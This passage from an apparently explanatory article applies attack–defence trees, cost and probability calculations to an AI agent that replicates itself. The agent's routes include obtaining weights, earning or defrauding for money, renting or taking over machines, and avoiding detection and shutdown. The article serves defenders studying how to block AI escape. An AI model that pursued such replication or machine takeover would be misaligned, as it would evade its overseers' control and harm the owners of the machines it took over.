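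The definition of a copy also affects which steps block every route. If it includes w2, guarding the developer's own file leaves three routes open. The set {w1, w2} blocks them all, but it is of little use to a defender, who can hardly prevent w2. If the definition excludes w2, {w1} is a blocking set. People who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether securing the weights is enough, because they define a copy differently.

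### Adding defences and the attacker's answers

A blocking set lists the steps to prevent, but not how to prevent them or whether the attacker could get round the attempt. Attack–defence trees show both. In Kordy and colleagues' version, any node can have a countermeasure from the opposing side attached to it. That countermeasure can have its own AND and OR nodes, and can be countered in turn.

In one example, a data centre has to keep its customers' data confidential. It installs locks, but a burglar can force them or open them with a key, so it also employs a security guard. The guard carries keys to every room, which makes the guard a target. Burglars can bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard. Overpowering the guard takes both superior numbers and weapons. Cameras monitored from another location counter all three attacks. The tree shows that hiring the guard blocked some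 attacks and made others possible, which a list of defences would not show.

The same thing works on a small part of the running tree. Suppose hosting companies check who their customers are (c), and the agent may be able to get past the check (a). Renting then succeeds if the agent completes r and either there is no check or the agent gets past it:

r ∧ (¬c ∨ a)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The agent would presumably face the same check when paying for replacement machines, so the analyst attaches c to k1 as well. If the agent cannot get past the check, r and k1 both fail, and only the two routes that rely entirely on takeover remain open. If it can, all six routes remain open, and the four that include k1 each need the extra step a. Here one countermeasure acts on two leaves, so a blocking set with two members may take one measure or several, and its size is a poor guide to the work involved.

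Most analyses of attack–defence trees have assigned numbers only to the attacker's steps, although defenders have budgets too. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) assign costs to both sides' steps. They assume that the defender buys defences first, and that the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works.

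One of their examples has two alternative attacks, costing 5 and 10. The defender can stop the cheaper attack for 4 and the dearer one for 8. The options are:

| Defender stops | Defender spends | Attacker must spend |
|---|---|---|
| neither attack | 0 | 5 |
| the cheaper attack | 4 | 10 |
| the dearer attack | 8 | 5 |
| both attacks | 12 | no attack works |

Stopping only the more expensive attack wastes the defender's budget, because the attacker would have used the cheaper one anyway. Copae and colleagues discard that row and keep the other three. These form a Pareto front, a set of options in which the defender cannot improve one cost without worsening the other. A defender with a budget of 8 should spend 4 and keep the rest. As with Schneier's safe, the attacker's cost rises only to the cost of the next alternative.

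Shared leaves change these results. Copae and colleagues also analysed a tree about stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. A single phishing attack, which tricks the customer into giving away login details, yields both the username and the password. When the researchers counted it as two separate attacks, the cheapest theft cost 90 and used the cash machine. When they counted it once, the cheapest theft cost 80 and used online banking. With 50 spent on defence, the attacker's cost was 165 when they counted phishing twice and 140 when they counted it correctly. These costs are unitless values for a worked case, so the direction of the error carries over to other trees but its size does not. Counting a shared leaf twice makes the attacker's task look harder than it is and may lead a defender to guard the wrong branch. The same error could occur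 in the running tree at m and t.

### Alternatives that are not equally open

An analyst can test without any numbers whether a proposed package of defences is complete. Suppose a developer secures its weights, and every hosting company runs a customer check that the agent can't get past. Together these defences prevent w1, r and k1, which closes five of the six routes. The remaining route is {w2, t, k2, d}, so the package would also have to prevent either t or k2. The analyst can also trace a disagreement about the result to a particular gate or leaf, and see whether settling it would change which sets block the root.

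The number of open routes does not measure danger. Splitting one leaf into two alternatives can double the count without giving the agent any new ability. Closing five routes out of six may achieve very little if the agent would have used the sixth.

The underlying weakness is that an OR node treats all its children as equally available to the agent. Downloading a public file and copying guarded weights out of a developer's systems are both single leaves under the same node, and the structure function gives each the value 1 if it succeeds, however unlikely that is. The claim that denying money blocks nothing therefore holds only for an agent that can take over machines and keep doing so for three months. If an agent can't take over any, t is impossible, four of the routes disappear, and m, r and k1 each become a blocking set alone. If it can take over its first machines but can't replace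 them that way, k2 is impossible, and preventing either m or k1 is enough.

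## Assigning costs to routes

Assigning a cost to each leaf distinguishes alternatives, such as w1 and w2, that are interchangeable in the structure function. The costs here are invented and in arbitrary units, so all figures computed from them are illustrative.

| Leaf | w1 | w2 | m | r | t | d | k1 | k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost (illustration)** | 40 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

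A route costs the sum of its leaves, so the six routes cost:

| Route (illustration) | With w2 | With w1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rents machines and pays to replace them (m, r, k1, d) | 26 | 64 |
| Takes machines over and replaces them the same way (t, k2, d) | 29 | 67 |
| Takes over its first machines and pays for replacements (t, m, k1, d) | 41 | 79 |

An analyst can test a defence by giving the step it prevents an infinite cost and finding the cheapest route again. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) does this for an attack on a server. An insider needs a connection to the internal network (€100) and a colleague's login details (€200), for a total of €300. A thief could steal the server for €400. A firewall stops outsiders, so their branch gets an infinite cost, and the insider's attack is the cheapest.

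In the running tree, denying money raises the cost of the cheapest attack only from 26 to 29, because the agent can take over machines instead. Denying takeover changes nothing, because the agent would rent machines anyway. Denying both leaves no route, but a defender who tried them one at a time, and judged each by how much it raised that cost, might give up before discovering this. Denying w2 would raise the cost to 64, by far the largest increase from any leaf that has a substitute, but hardly anyone could do it.

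### Working upwards from the leaves

If a diagram has no shared leaves, the analyst can find the cheapest attack without listing the routes. Working up from the leaves, the analyst visits each node once, adding the children's costs at an AND node and taking the smallest at an OR node. The earlier diagram with ten OR nodes and 59,049 routes requires only ten comparisons of three numbers and one sum.

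Other measures need different rules, and not every pair of rules works. Mauw and Oostdijk call a set of values together with one rule for OR nodes and one for AND nodes an attribute domain. Each rule must give the same result however the analyst orders or groups the children. The AND rule (△) must also distribute over the OR rule (▽):

x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z)

For costs, this becomes x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). Choosing the cheaper alternative and then adding an expense gives the same total as adding the expense to both alternatives and then choosing the cheaper one. The analyst can therefore discard the more expensive child at each OR node without looking at the rest of the tree.

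Minimal skill also meets the condition. An attacker needs enough skill for the hardest step on a route, so the value at an AND node is the largest among its children, and the value at an OR node is the smallest. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues add two versions of minimal time. If the attacker does one step after another, times add up as costs do. If all the steps can run at once, the AND node takes as long as its slowest child.

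Neither version of minimal time quite fits replication. Suppose the invented costs were days, and the agent wanted one running copy on rented machines. It could fetch the weights during the 15 days it spent obtaining money and renting, then deploy in 3 days, for a total of 18. Adding all the steps gives 20 days, and taking the longest step gives 10. An ordered AND node would give the correct 18. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extend the bottom-up rule to ordered nodes, but only for diagrams without shared leaves. They leave an efficient general method for diagrams with both ordered nodes and shared leaves as an open problem.

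The condition also explains why an analyst can't work out Mauw and Oostdijk's sum of defence costs node by node, adding at OR nodes and taking the smallest value at AND nodes. Suppose the agent needs d and one source of weights, and preventing d costs a defender 5, preventing w1 costs 3 and preventing w2 costs 4. Working up the tree, the analyst takes the smaller of 5 for d and 3 + 4 for both sources of weights, which gives 5. Working from the list of routes, the analyst adds 3 for stopping {w1, d} to 4 for stopping {w2, d}, which gives 7. The results differ because taking a minimum does not distribute over addition.

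### Paying once or paying again

Applied to the whole running tree, the bottom-up rule gives:

- weights: min(40, 2) = 2;
- compute: min(10 + 5, 20) = 15;
- deployment: 3;
- upkeep: min(10 + 6, 20 + 4) = 16;
- root: 2 + 15 + 3 + 16 = 36.

The cheapest route costs 26. The rule's result is 10 too high because it counts the cost of getting money twice, once under compute and once under upkeep. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an attacker needs a or b, and also b or c, where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The rule counts b twice and gives 4, but doing b once satisfies both OR nodes and costs 2.

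The error can also hide which route is cheapest. If t cost 16 instead of 20, the agent could take over machines for a total of 25, less than the 26 it would spend on renting. The rule would still select renting and give 36.

Whether 36 is an error depends on what the analyst meant by m. Kordy and colleagues argue that a question about costs must specify, among other things, whether the attacker can reuse resources. Mauw and Oostdijk keep both copies of a repeated leaf, but they note that an analyst could drop one only if the measure satisfies x △ x = x. This holds for skill, since a step of difficulty 10 is no harder the second time, but not for measures that are added, since 10 + 10 is 20.

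If m is an ability that the agent acquires once, such as a line of work that keeps paying, renting costs 26. If the agent spends all its money on its first machines and has to earn more to replace them, renting costs 36. Renting is then the cheapest attack only if the cost of takeover also counts twice. If the agent can reuse its ability to take over machines, takeover is cheaper, at 29.

| What the agent must pay for twice (illustration) | Cheapest attack | With money denied | With takeover denied |
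|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26 | 29 | 26 |
| Money only | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Takeover only | 26 | 49 | 26 |
| Both | 36 | 49 | 36 |

The answer affects what a defender should do first. When the agent can reuse both, denying money helps a little and denying takeover does not help at all. When only money runs out, the reverse is true. The agent in the running example can reuse both, so the right figure is 26. Many real steps probably combine a one-time cost with a cost per use. If the agent spent 7 units once to find a source of money and 3 more each time it used that source, renting would cost 29, the same as takeover.

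### Exact costs when leaves are shared

The running tree has only two shared leaves, m and t, so an analyst can avoid counting them twice by considering each combination of whether the agent completes m and whether it completes t. Within each combination, the rest of the tree has no shared leaves, so the bottom-up rule works.

| Money (m) | Takeover (t) | Cost of m and t | Cheapest way to finish | Total (illustration) |
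|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| No | No | 0 | none | no attack |

Each additional shared leaf doubles the number of combinations, so twenty shared leaves would give about a million. Budde and Stoelinga gave the first version of the proof that finding a smallest attack is NP-hard in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021).

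The proof turns logic puzzles into attack trees. In a simple version, the puzzle has n true-or-false statements and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". Each statement gets two leaves, one for true and one for false, under an OR node. Each condition gets an OR node over the leaves that would satisfy it. All the OR nodes go under one AND node at the root. Any successful attack needs at least n leaves, one for each statement, and an attack with exactly n exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to find the smallest attack would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. If every leaf costs 1, the smallest attack is also the cheapest, so finding the cheapest attack is just as hard.

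In practice, analysts can often get exact answers with a binary decision diagram. The diagram has the leaves in a fixed order and branches on whether the attacker completes each one, until every path ends in success or failure. Paths that leave exactly the same questions open share one copy of the rest of the diagram. In the running tree, every path on which the agent has secured both compute and upkeep leaves only weights and deployment to settle, so all of these paths can share that part.

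The analyst then calculates costs by working backwards from the ends of the paths. Success has a cost of 0 and failure an infinite cost. At each branching point, the analyst takes the smaller of two numbers: the cost of continuing without the step, and the cost of continuing with it plus the cost of the step itself. No path passes the same leaf twice, so no cost is counted twice. Some paths include unnecessary steps, like the attack costing 39 in the table above. These paths don't affect the lowest cost as long as no step has a negative cost, because removing an unnecessary step then never makes an attack cost more.

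These diagrams can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Their size depends on the order of the leaves, and finding the best order is NP-hard, though there are rules of thumb for finding a good one. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report that the diagrams are often small in practice. The researchers also reduce the work by calculating separately any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its top node. In the running tree, the weights branch is such a part, so the analyst can replace it with a single leaf costing 2. Compute and upkeep have to be calculated together because they share m and t.

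Minimal skill can be calculated without any of this. If the invented costs were skill levels, the bottom-up rule would give 10 for both compute and upkeep, and 10 at the root, which is the correct answer for renting. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up rule remains correct with shared leaves if repeating a value changes nothing and adding a step never improves the result. Minimal time also meets these conditions when all steps run at once.

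### What an AI agent pays

An arbitrary unit of cost doesn't specify what the analyst is counting. In case studies and earlier papers, Kordy and colleagues found trees that measured attackers' costs, time, resources, penalties and detectability. For an AI agent, the most relevant measures are probably money, time, computation and risk of detection.

The invented costs are better read as effort than as dollars, because one of the leaves, m, produces money. In dollars, m would have a negative cost if the agent earned more than it spent on earning. Adding m to the takeover route would then make the route cheaper, and the cheapest attack would no longer be a minimal one. A sum of dollar costs also ignores the order of income and spending, but an agent that starts with no money must earn some before it can rent a machine.

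The time a route takes depends partly on the agent and partly on others. The agent may be able to work without breaks and on several steps at once, but it can't hurry a company that takes two days to approve a new customer.

The cost of computation depends on where the agent runs. In the running example, it starts on its developer's machines, so the developer pays for the early steps, but using those machines may leave records that make the agent easier to detect. Once it runs elsewhere, it has to find computing power itself.

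Being detected is also likely to harm an agent most at the beginning, when its developer can shut down the only copy. Once the agent has several copies, it loses just one if the developer notices and shuts that one down. A tree with a single number on each leaf can't show this change.

In some cases, what human attackers pay or charge is a reasonable guide to leaf costs. An agent that rents a machine presumably pays the same price as any other customer, and Air and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives some indication of hardware prices. But a human attacker's price also covers working hours, scarce skills and the risk of prison. Even among human attackers, Schneier's graduate students and organised criminals needed different values for the same safe. Long, repetitive work may cost an agent far less than it costs a person, whereas steps that need a legal identity or someone's physical presence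 may cost it more.

If every cost were half as high for an agent as for a human, the cheapest route would stay the same, but some costs would fall and others wouldn't. In the running tree, renting costs 26 and takeover costs 9 plus the cost of t, so takeover becomes the cheapest route if t costs less than 17. Denying the agent money would then achieve nothing. For an analyst who has borrowed the figure of 20 for t from human attackers, whether the agent's own figure is above or below 17 matters more than its exact value.

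If the exact costs are unknown, the analyst can give each leaf a lowest and a highest plausible value. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that two calculations, one with all the low values and one with all the high ones, then give the range for the cheapest attack. If t could cost anything from 10 to 40 and the other costs were certain, the cheapest attack would cost between 19 and 26. The upper limit is 26 because the agent can always rent. All these figures assume that every step the agent pays for works.

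### Several costs at once

Measures can point to different routes. Suppose hosting companies keep careful records, while the owners of badly protected machines rarely check them. The analyst might then give the leaves these values for exposure, again invented: w1 9, w2 1, m 6, r 4, t 5, d 1, k1 4 and k2 3. Adding them up for the three routes that use published weights gives:

| Route with w2 (illustration) | Cost | Exposure |
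|---|---|---|
| Rents machines and pays to replace them | 26 | 16 |
| Takes machines over and replaces them the same way | 29 | 10 |
| Takes over its first machines and pays for replacements | 41 | 17 |

Renting is the cheapest route, and takeover is the least exposed. The mixed route costs more and is more exposed than either, so an agent that considered only cost and exposure would have no reason to choose it. Renting and takeover therefore form the Pareto front.

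The analyst could instead combine the two measures into one, but would need to know how much cost the agent would accept to avoid a unit of exposure. In this example, the agent would take machines over if it would accept more than half a unit of cost, and rent them if it would accept less. Nobody is likely to know this rate for an AI agent, but the analyst can find the Pareto front without it. A defender can still tell that denying money would have no effect on an agent that puts secrecy first.

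The calculation resembles the one for a single cost, except that each node holds a set of pairs. At an OR node, the analyst pools the children's pairs. At an AND node, the analyst adds up one pair from each child, in every possible combination. After each step, the analyst discards any pair that another pair beats. In the weights branch, for example, (40, 9) is discarded at once because (2, 1) beats it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that these operations satisfy the distributive condition. Shared leaves cause the same double counting as before, and a decision diagram avoids it in the same way.

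Adding a measure tends to keep more routes on the front. All three routes that use w1 drop out above because copying the weights costs more and exposes the agent more than using published ones. But if the agent is a closed model stronger than any published one, and the analyst adds the copy's strength as a third measure, two of those routes return to the front, which then has four of the six. With enough measures, every route might be best at something, and the front would no longer narrow the choice.

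### Damage from unfinished attacks

All these calculations leave out the damage done by an attacker who fails to reach the root. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) point out that a robber who uses explosives on a cash machine may destroy the machine without getting any money. They assign damage to inner nodes as well as to leaves and the root, and add up the damage of every node that an attack reaches. They then look for the attacks that do the most damage at each level of cost.

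Considering only minimal attacks can miss part of the Pareto front, because an unnecessary step can add damage. In one example, an attacker wants to stop a factory's production. A cyberattack costs 1 and does $200,000 of damage. Also forcing the door raises the total cost to 3 and the damage to $210,000, even though the cyberattack has already stopped production. Forcing the door and planting a bomb, with no cyberattack, costs 5 and does $310,000 of damage by destroying the production robot. All three attacks are on the Pareto front, but the second is not minimal.

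The researchers also analysed a published tree of attacks on a data server. The front contained five attacks besides the option of doing nothing. One of the five never reached the root, and an analysis restricted to minimal attacks would have found only one of them. In another published tree, the root goal was to learn the location of one giant panda in a reserve. Taking control of the base station was only a step towards that goal, but it did more damage than reaching the goal because it revealed where all the pandas were. The damage values are rough. Those for the server are unitless scores that combine lost revenue with items such as public embarrassment, and the researchers estimated the panda values themselves.

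In the running tree, {d} is the only blocking set with a single member, so deployment is the only step that defenders could block on its own to stop replication. However, an agent that fails only at deployment may already have defrauded people and taken over their machines. Preventing m and t instead would stop those harms too. An agent stopped at deployment may also have left a copy of its weights on an outside machine. If the copy stays there, a later attempt with the same weights can skip w1, which lowers the cost of its cheapest route from 64 to 24.

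## Assigning probabilities to steps and routes

A route's cost is what an agent would have to spend on it if every step worked. Assigning probabilities to the steps lets an analyst account for failures and estimate how likely the agent is to reach the root. The probabilities used here for the running tree are invented, like its costs, so all figures computed from them are illustrative.

### What the number on a leaf means

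An analyst who writes 0.3 beside t could mean that the agent has a 30% chance of trying to take over machines, of succeeding if it tries, or of succeeding without anyone noticing. Each is worth estimating, but a tree that mixes them gives a meaningless result.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agent sets out to replicate at all. This is a single decision, so the analyst should multiply the final root value by 0.2 once. If the analyst instead includes this factor in every leaf, a route with five leaves is multiplied by 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, which makes the result 625 times too small. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, avoid this by estimating separately how often somebody starts an attack, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much harm follows.

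Detection can be counted twice in a similar way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They sometimes left out a separate step for evading defences because the probabilities of the other steps already allowed for it. The opposite mistake is to omit detection by using a success rate from an unmonitored test for a step that would be monitored.

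In the running example, a leaf's probability is the chance that the agent succeeds at the step if it tries once and already has whatever the step requires. If the agent gets caught in a way that ruins the other steps, the step counts as a failure. If d is 0.8, for example, the agent gets a copy working in eight out of ten cases where it has weights and a machine.

### The rules for AND and OR

At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the children's probabilities. At an OR node, the analyst multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

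P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Both rules assume that the children are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds does not change the probability that another does. The AND rule also works without independence if each probability is conditional on the success of all the earlier steps. For their cybersecurity models, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate each step's probability conditional only on the step before it. This simplification is safe if an attack can reach a step only by succeeding at every earlier one, but not if two distant steps depend on each other in some other way.

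The OR rule also assumes that the agent tries every child. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one option rules out the rest. In their example, an attacker could smuggle data out through the network or on an insider's USB stick, but using both would risk exposure. A CHOICE node has the probability of whichever child the attacker picks.

The running example uses these values:

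| Leaf | w1 | w2 | m | r | t | d | k1 | k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability (illustration)** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The weights branch has no shared leaves, so the OR rule gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. Compute and upkeep share m and t, so the analyst has to consider each combination of those two leaves, as with costs:

| Money (m) | Takeover (t) | Chance of this combination | Chance of then getting compute and upkeep | Product (illustration) |
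|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.1470 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.0750 |
| No | No | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent already has machines and needs only one of k1 and k2, so the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With money alone it needs both r and k1, and with takeover alone it needs k2. The products add up to 0.3495, and multiplying by 0.91 for weights and 0.8 for deployment gives a probability of 0.254 at the root.

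Working up the tree without allowing for the shared leaves gives only 0.166. That calculation treats getting money as two independent events, so an agent that rents machines and pays to replace them has to succeed at both. Under an OR node, the bottom-up rule overestimates the probability instead. If an attacker needs a and b, or a and c, and each has a probability of 0.5, the correct answer is 0.375 but the bottom-up rule gives 0.4375. An analyst therefore can't treat the bottom-up result as an upper or lower limit.

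A defender can now ask how much each step matters by setting its probability to 0. The costs from the earlier example are alongside for comparison:

| Step denied (illustration) | Chance of reaching the root | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 26 |
| w1: copying its own weights | 0.252 | 26 |
| k2: replacing machines by takeover | 0.183 | 26 |
| t: taking over machines | 0.153 | 26 |
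| r: renting machines | 0.147 | 29 |
| m: obtaining money | 0.109 | 29 |
| k1: paying for replacements | 0.109 | 29 |
| w2: using published weights | 0.028 | 64 |
| d: deploying a copy | 0 | no attack |

Denying money has a larger effect than denying takeover on both the cheapest attack and the chance of success. Denying takeover reduces the chance of success by 40% but doesn't change the cheapest attack. The chance of success also differs between denying m and denying r, because an agent that has money but can't rent may still start on machines it has taken over and pay for replacements.

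Most of this disagreement comes from assuming that the agent tries every route. If it committed to one, it would choose renting with published weights, which has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.151 chance of success, over relying on takeover, which has a 0.108 chance. Denying it money would then reduce its chance to 0.108, and denying takeover would change nothing, just as with costs. A defence against takeover is therefore worth more against an agent that would try several routes.

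### One skill behind many steps

It is hard to justify assuming that the steps succeed independently when one agent carries out all of them. An agent that is good at using unfamiliar software will probably be better at renting or taking over machines and at deploying a copy of itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume independence even though AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it.

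The effect can be large. Four leaves that each have a probability of 0.5 may be independent, or they may all succeed or fail together. In the intermediate case below, the agent has an even chance of having a general skill. Each step succeeds with a probability of 0.9 if the agent has the skill and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Four leaves at 0.5 (illustration) | Under AND | Under OR |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0625 | 0.94 |
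| Partly dependent on one skill | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fully dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This kind of dependence makes a long route more likely to succeed than the product of its step probabilities would indicate, and makes spare alternatives less valuable. The two effects partly offset each other in a tree with both AND and OR nodes, so the analyst has to calculate the net result.

For the running tree, suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, with these values:

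| Leaf (illustration) | w1 | w2 | m | r | t | d | k1 | k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong agent** | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Weak agent** | 0 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every leaf still has its original value on average, but the strong agent reaches the root with probability 0.73 and the weak one with probability 0.03, so the average is 0.38 instead of 0.254. This average describes neither agent well, and a defender would do better to find out which agent they face.

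Like skill, a customer check or a lost internet connection could be a common cause that affects several leaves at once. When the analyst can name the cause, the solution is to add it as a node above the leaves it affects and calculate each case separately, as in this example. In Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity models, a benchmark score (the result of a standard set of test tasks) plays this role because the probabilities of many steps depend on it.

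When the cause is unknown, analysts can use a copula, a function that sets how strongly quantities move together without changing the probabilities of each one alone. Murray and colleagues mention copulas but leave them out to keep their model simple. Analysts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of quantities is linked, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. The eight leaves of the running tree form 28 pairs.

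### Trying again

The calculation so far assumes that the agent tries each leaf once. If it could try to take over machines five times, and each attempt had an independent 0.3 chance of success, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. But if it fails because it lacks the necessary ability, and neither the targets nor its methods change, its overall chance stays at 0.3 however many times it tries.

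A 30% success rate could come from agents that each succeed on 30% of attempts, or from a mixture in which 40% of agents succeed on 75% of attempts and the rest never succeed. The probability that an agent succeeds at least once in five attempts would be 0.83 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst needs results from repeated attempts by the same agent on the same task.

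Assuming independence can also lead an analyst to underestimate the danger. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who sends deceptive emails and uses the first 100 failures to design the next attempt. Treating every attempt as equally likely to succeed would make eventual success look less likely than it is.

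But a failed attempt may alert somebody. If each failure carries a 0.2 chance that the defender stops the agent for good, the probability of succeeding at t within five attempts falls from 0.83 to 0.64. Even with unlimited attempts, it would be only 0.68.

Retries can change which defence matters most. If the agent gets five independent attempts, with no risk of the defender stopping it, t rises to 0.83 and the probability at the root of the running tree rises to 0.43. Denying money then lowers the root probability to 0.30, while denying takeover lowers it to 0.15, so denying takeover is now the more effective defence, reversing the earlier ranking. Limiting repeated attempts could therefore be a useful defence against t even if it made no single attempt harder.

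### An attacker who weighs gain against loss

Trying every leaf in the running example's tree has a total cost of 90 units, compared with 26 for the lowest-cost route. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much the agent values success.

Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, model an attack as a gamble with a price. The attacker pays for preparation, then succeeds or fails, and may get caught either way. In one of their examples, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 0.1 chance of gaining $150,000. The average penalty is $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, allowing for the chance of getting caught. The expected outcome is

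−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100

so a rational attacker wouldn't attack. But if the chance of success were 0.101 instead of 0.1, the attack would make an average profit of $49. Near the break-even point, an analyst would need to know the probability far more precisely than anyone is likely to.

Buldas and colleagues assumed that the attacker picks a single child at each OR node. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, allow the attacker to attempt several alternatives. For every set of leaves that could reach the root, they calculate

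outcome = chance of reaching the root × gain − expected expenses

A leaf's expected expenses are its cost plus the average of the penalties for success and failure, weighted by the probability of each. The attacker chooses the set with the highest outcome, or does nothing if every outcome is negative.

In their example, the attacker needs C and at least one of A and B. Each step has a 0.8 chance of success and expected expenses of 1,100, and reaching the root is worth 10,000. Attempting A and C gives 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B raises the chance to 0.768 and the outcome to 4,380, so it is worth paying for a step that may turn out to be unnecessary. The same calculation for the running tree, without penalties, gives:

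| What the agent attempts (illustration) | Cost | Chance | Outcome if success is worth 150 | Worth 200 | Worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, with w2 | 26 | 0.151 | −3.3 | 4.2 | 19.4 |
| Takeover, with w2 | 29 | 0.108 | −12.8 | −7.4 | 3.4 |
| Both, with w2 | 50 | 0.252 | −12.3 | 0.3 | 25.5 |
| Every leaf | 90 | 0.254 | −51.8 | −39.1 | −13.7 |

The agent does nothing if success is worth 150, rents if it is worth 200, and attempts both renting and takeover if it is worth 300. It would add w1, copying its own weights, only if success were worth more than about 14,300, because w1 costs 40 and hardly improves its chances while w2 is available.

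The defender can therefore sometimes stop an attack without blocking every route. If success is worth 200 and the agent cannot obtain money, its best remaining option has a negative outcome, so it doesn't attack, even though m is not a blocking set. If success is worth 300, an agent denied money just switches to another route.

The calculation assumes that the agent chooses a set of steps in advance and pays for all of them, even if an early failure makes the rest pointless. Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge that a real attacker might stop, and an agent that could also change route would do better still. Exact answers also take much longer to compute for larger trees because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jürgenson and Willemson tested their program on 500 random trees with at most 27 leaves because larger trees took too long.

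For a human attacker, a penalty might be a fine or a prison sentence, neither of which has an obvious equivalent for software. An AI agent could lose its machines, its money or its access to the internet, and its developer could shut it down or retrain it to stop pursuing the goal. Each of these works as a penalty only if the agent takes it into account when choosing what to do. If the agent is indifferent to being shut down, losing a running copy matters only because it makes the goal harder to reach.

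Suppose that a failed takeover carries a penalty of 20 units because the developer discovers what the agent is doing. Takeover fails with probability 0.7, so the expected penalty is 14. If success is worth 300, the expected value of attempting both renting and takeover falls from 25.5 to 11.5, so the agent prefers to rent even though takeover is no harder than before.

The value of success is even harder to estimate. Buldas and colleagues assign monetary values to other motives, though they accept that terrorism does not fit the model well. An agent might try to replicate to achieve some other goal, or because somebody told it to, and neither has a market price. The model is therefore more useful for finding the points at which an agent's choice changes than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

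### Where the numbers could come from

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare evaluations, historical records and expert judgement as sources of data for AI risk models. Each source has a different weakness for estimating a leaf probability.

Evaluations match the definition of a leaf most closely, because the tester can give the agent one task and count successes. But the workshop's participants worried that models might recognise a test and behave differently, and that developers under-report results. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely it is to succeed in practice. For instance, a success rate measured on deliberately vulnerable servers gives a value for t only for similar servers.

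Records of real incidents avoid the artificial setting, but they usually omit the number of failed attempts. Twelve known takeovers would imply a probability of 0.3 if there had been 40 attempts and 0.003 if there had been 4,000. Records also tend to omit how much of the work an AI system did. Buldas and colleagues noted that a targeted attack may happen only once in a given setting and leave no statistics. They found rough expert estimates for simple events, such as an outsider attempting to get into a system, but not for the final losses. A tree is useful here because it builds the probability of a rare event from steps that are easier to estimate.

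The remaining source of probabilities is expert judgement. In the 2025 cybersecurity models, the starting values for attackers without AI came mainly from historical data and case studies, but human experts, or an AI model standing in for them, estimated how much AI would change those values. Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees for these models, but decided that one typical network couldn't represent a whole class of targets and that a full tree might require an impossible number of estimates. Instead, they used the broader tactics in MITRE ATT&CK as steps and divided some of them into techniques joined by AND, OR or CHOICE. In all nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by governments, human attackers use AI as a tool, so the models provide no values for an agent replicating by itself.

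Their method could still be used for a replication tree. Experts consider a series of increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. For each task, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step using an AI model that could reliably solve that task but no harder ones. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Because each probability is tied to a benchmark score, the analyst can look up a new model's values without asking the experts again, at least until models solve the whole benchmark.

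Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, with ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty. The eight leaves of the running tree would require 40 estimates from each expert in every round.

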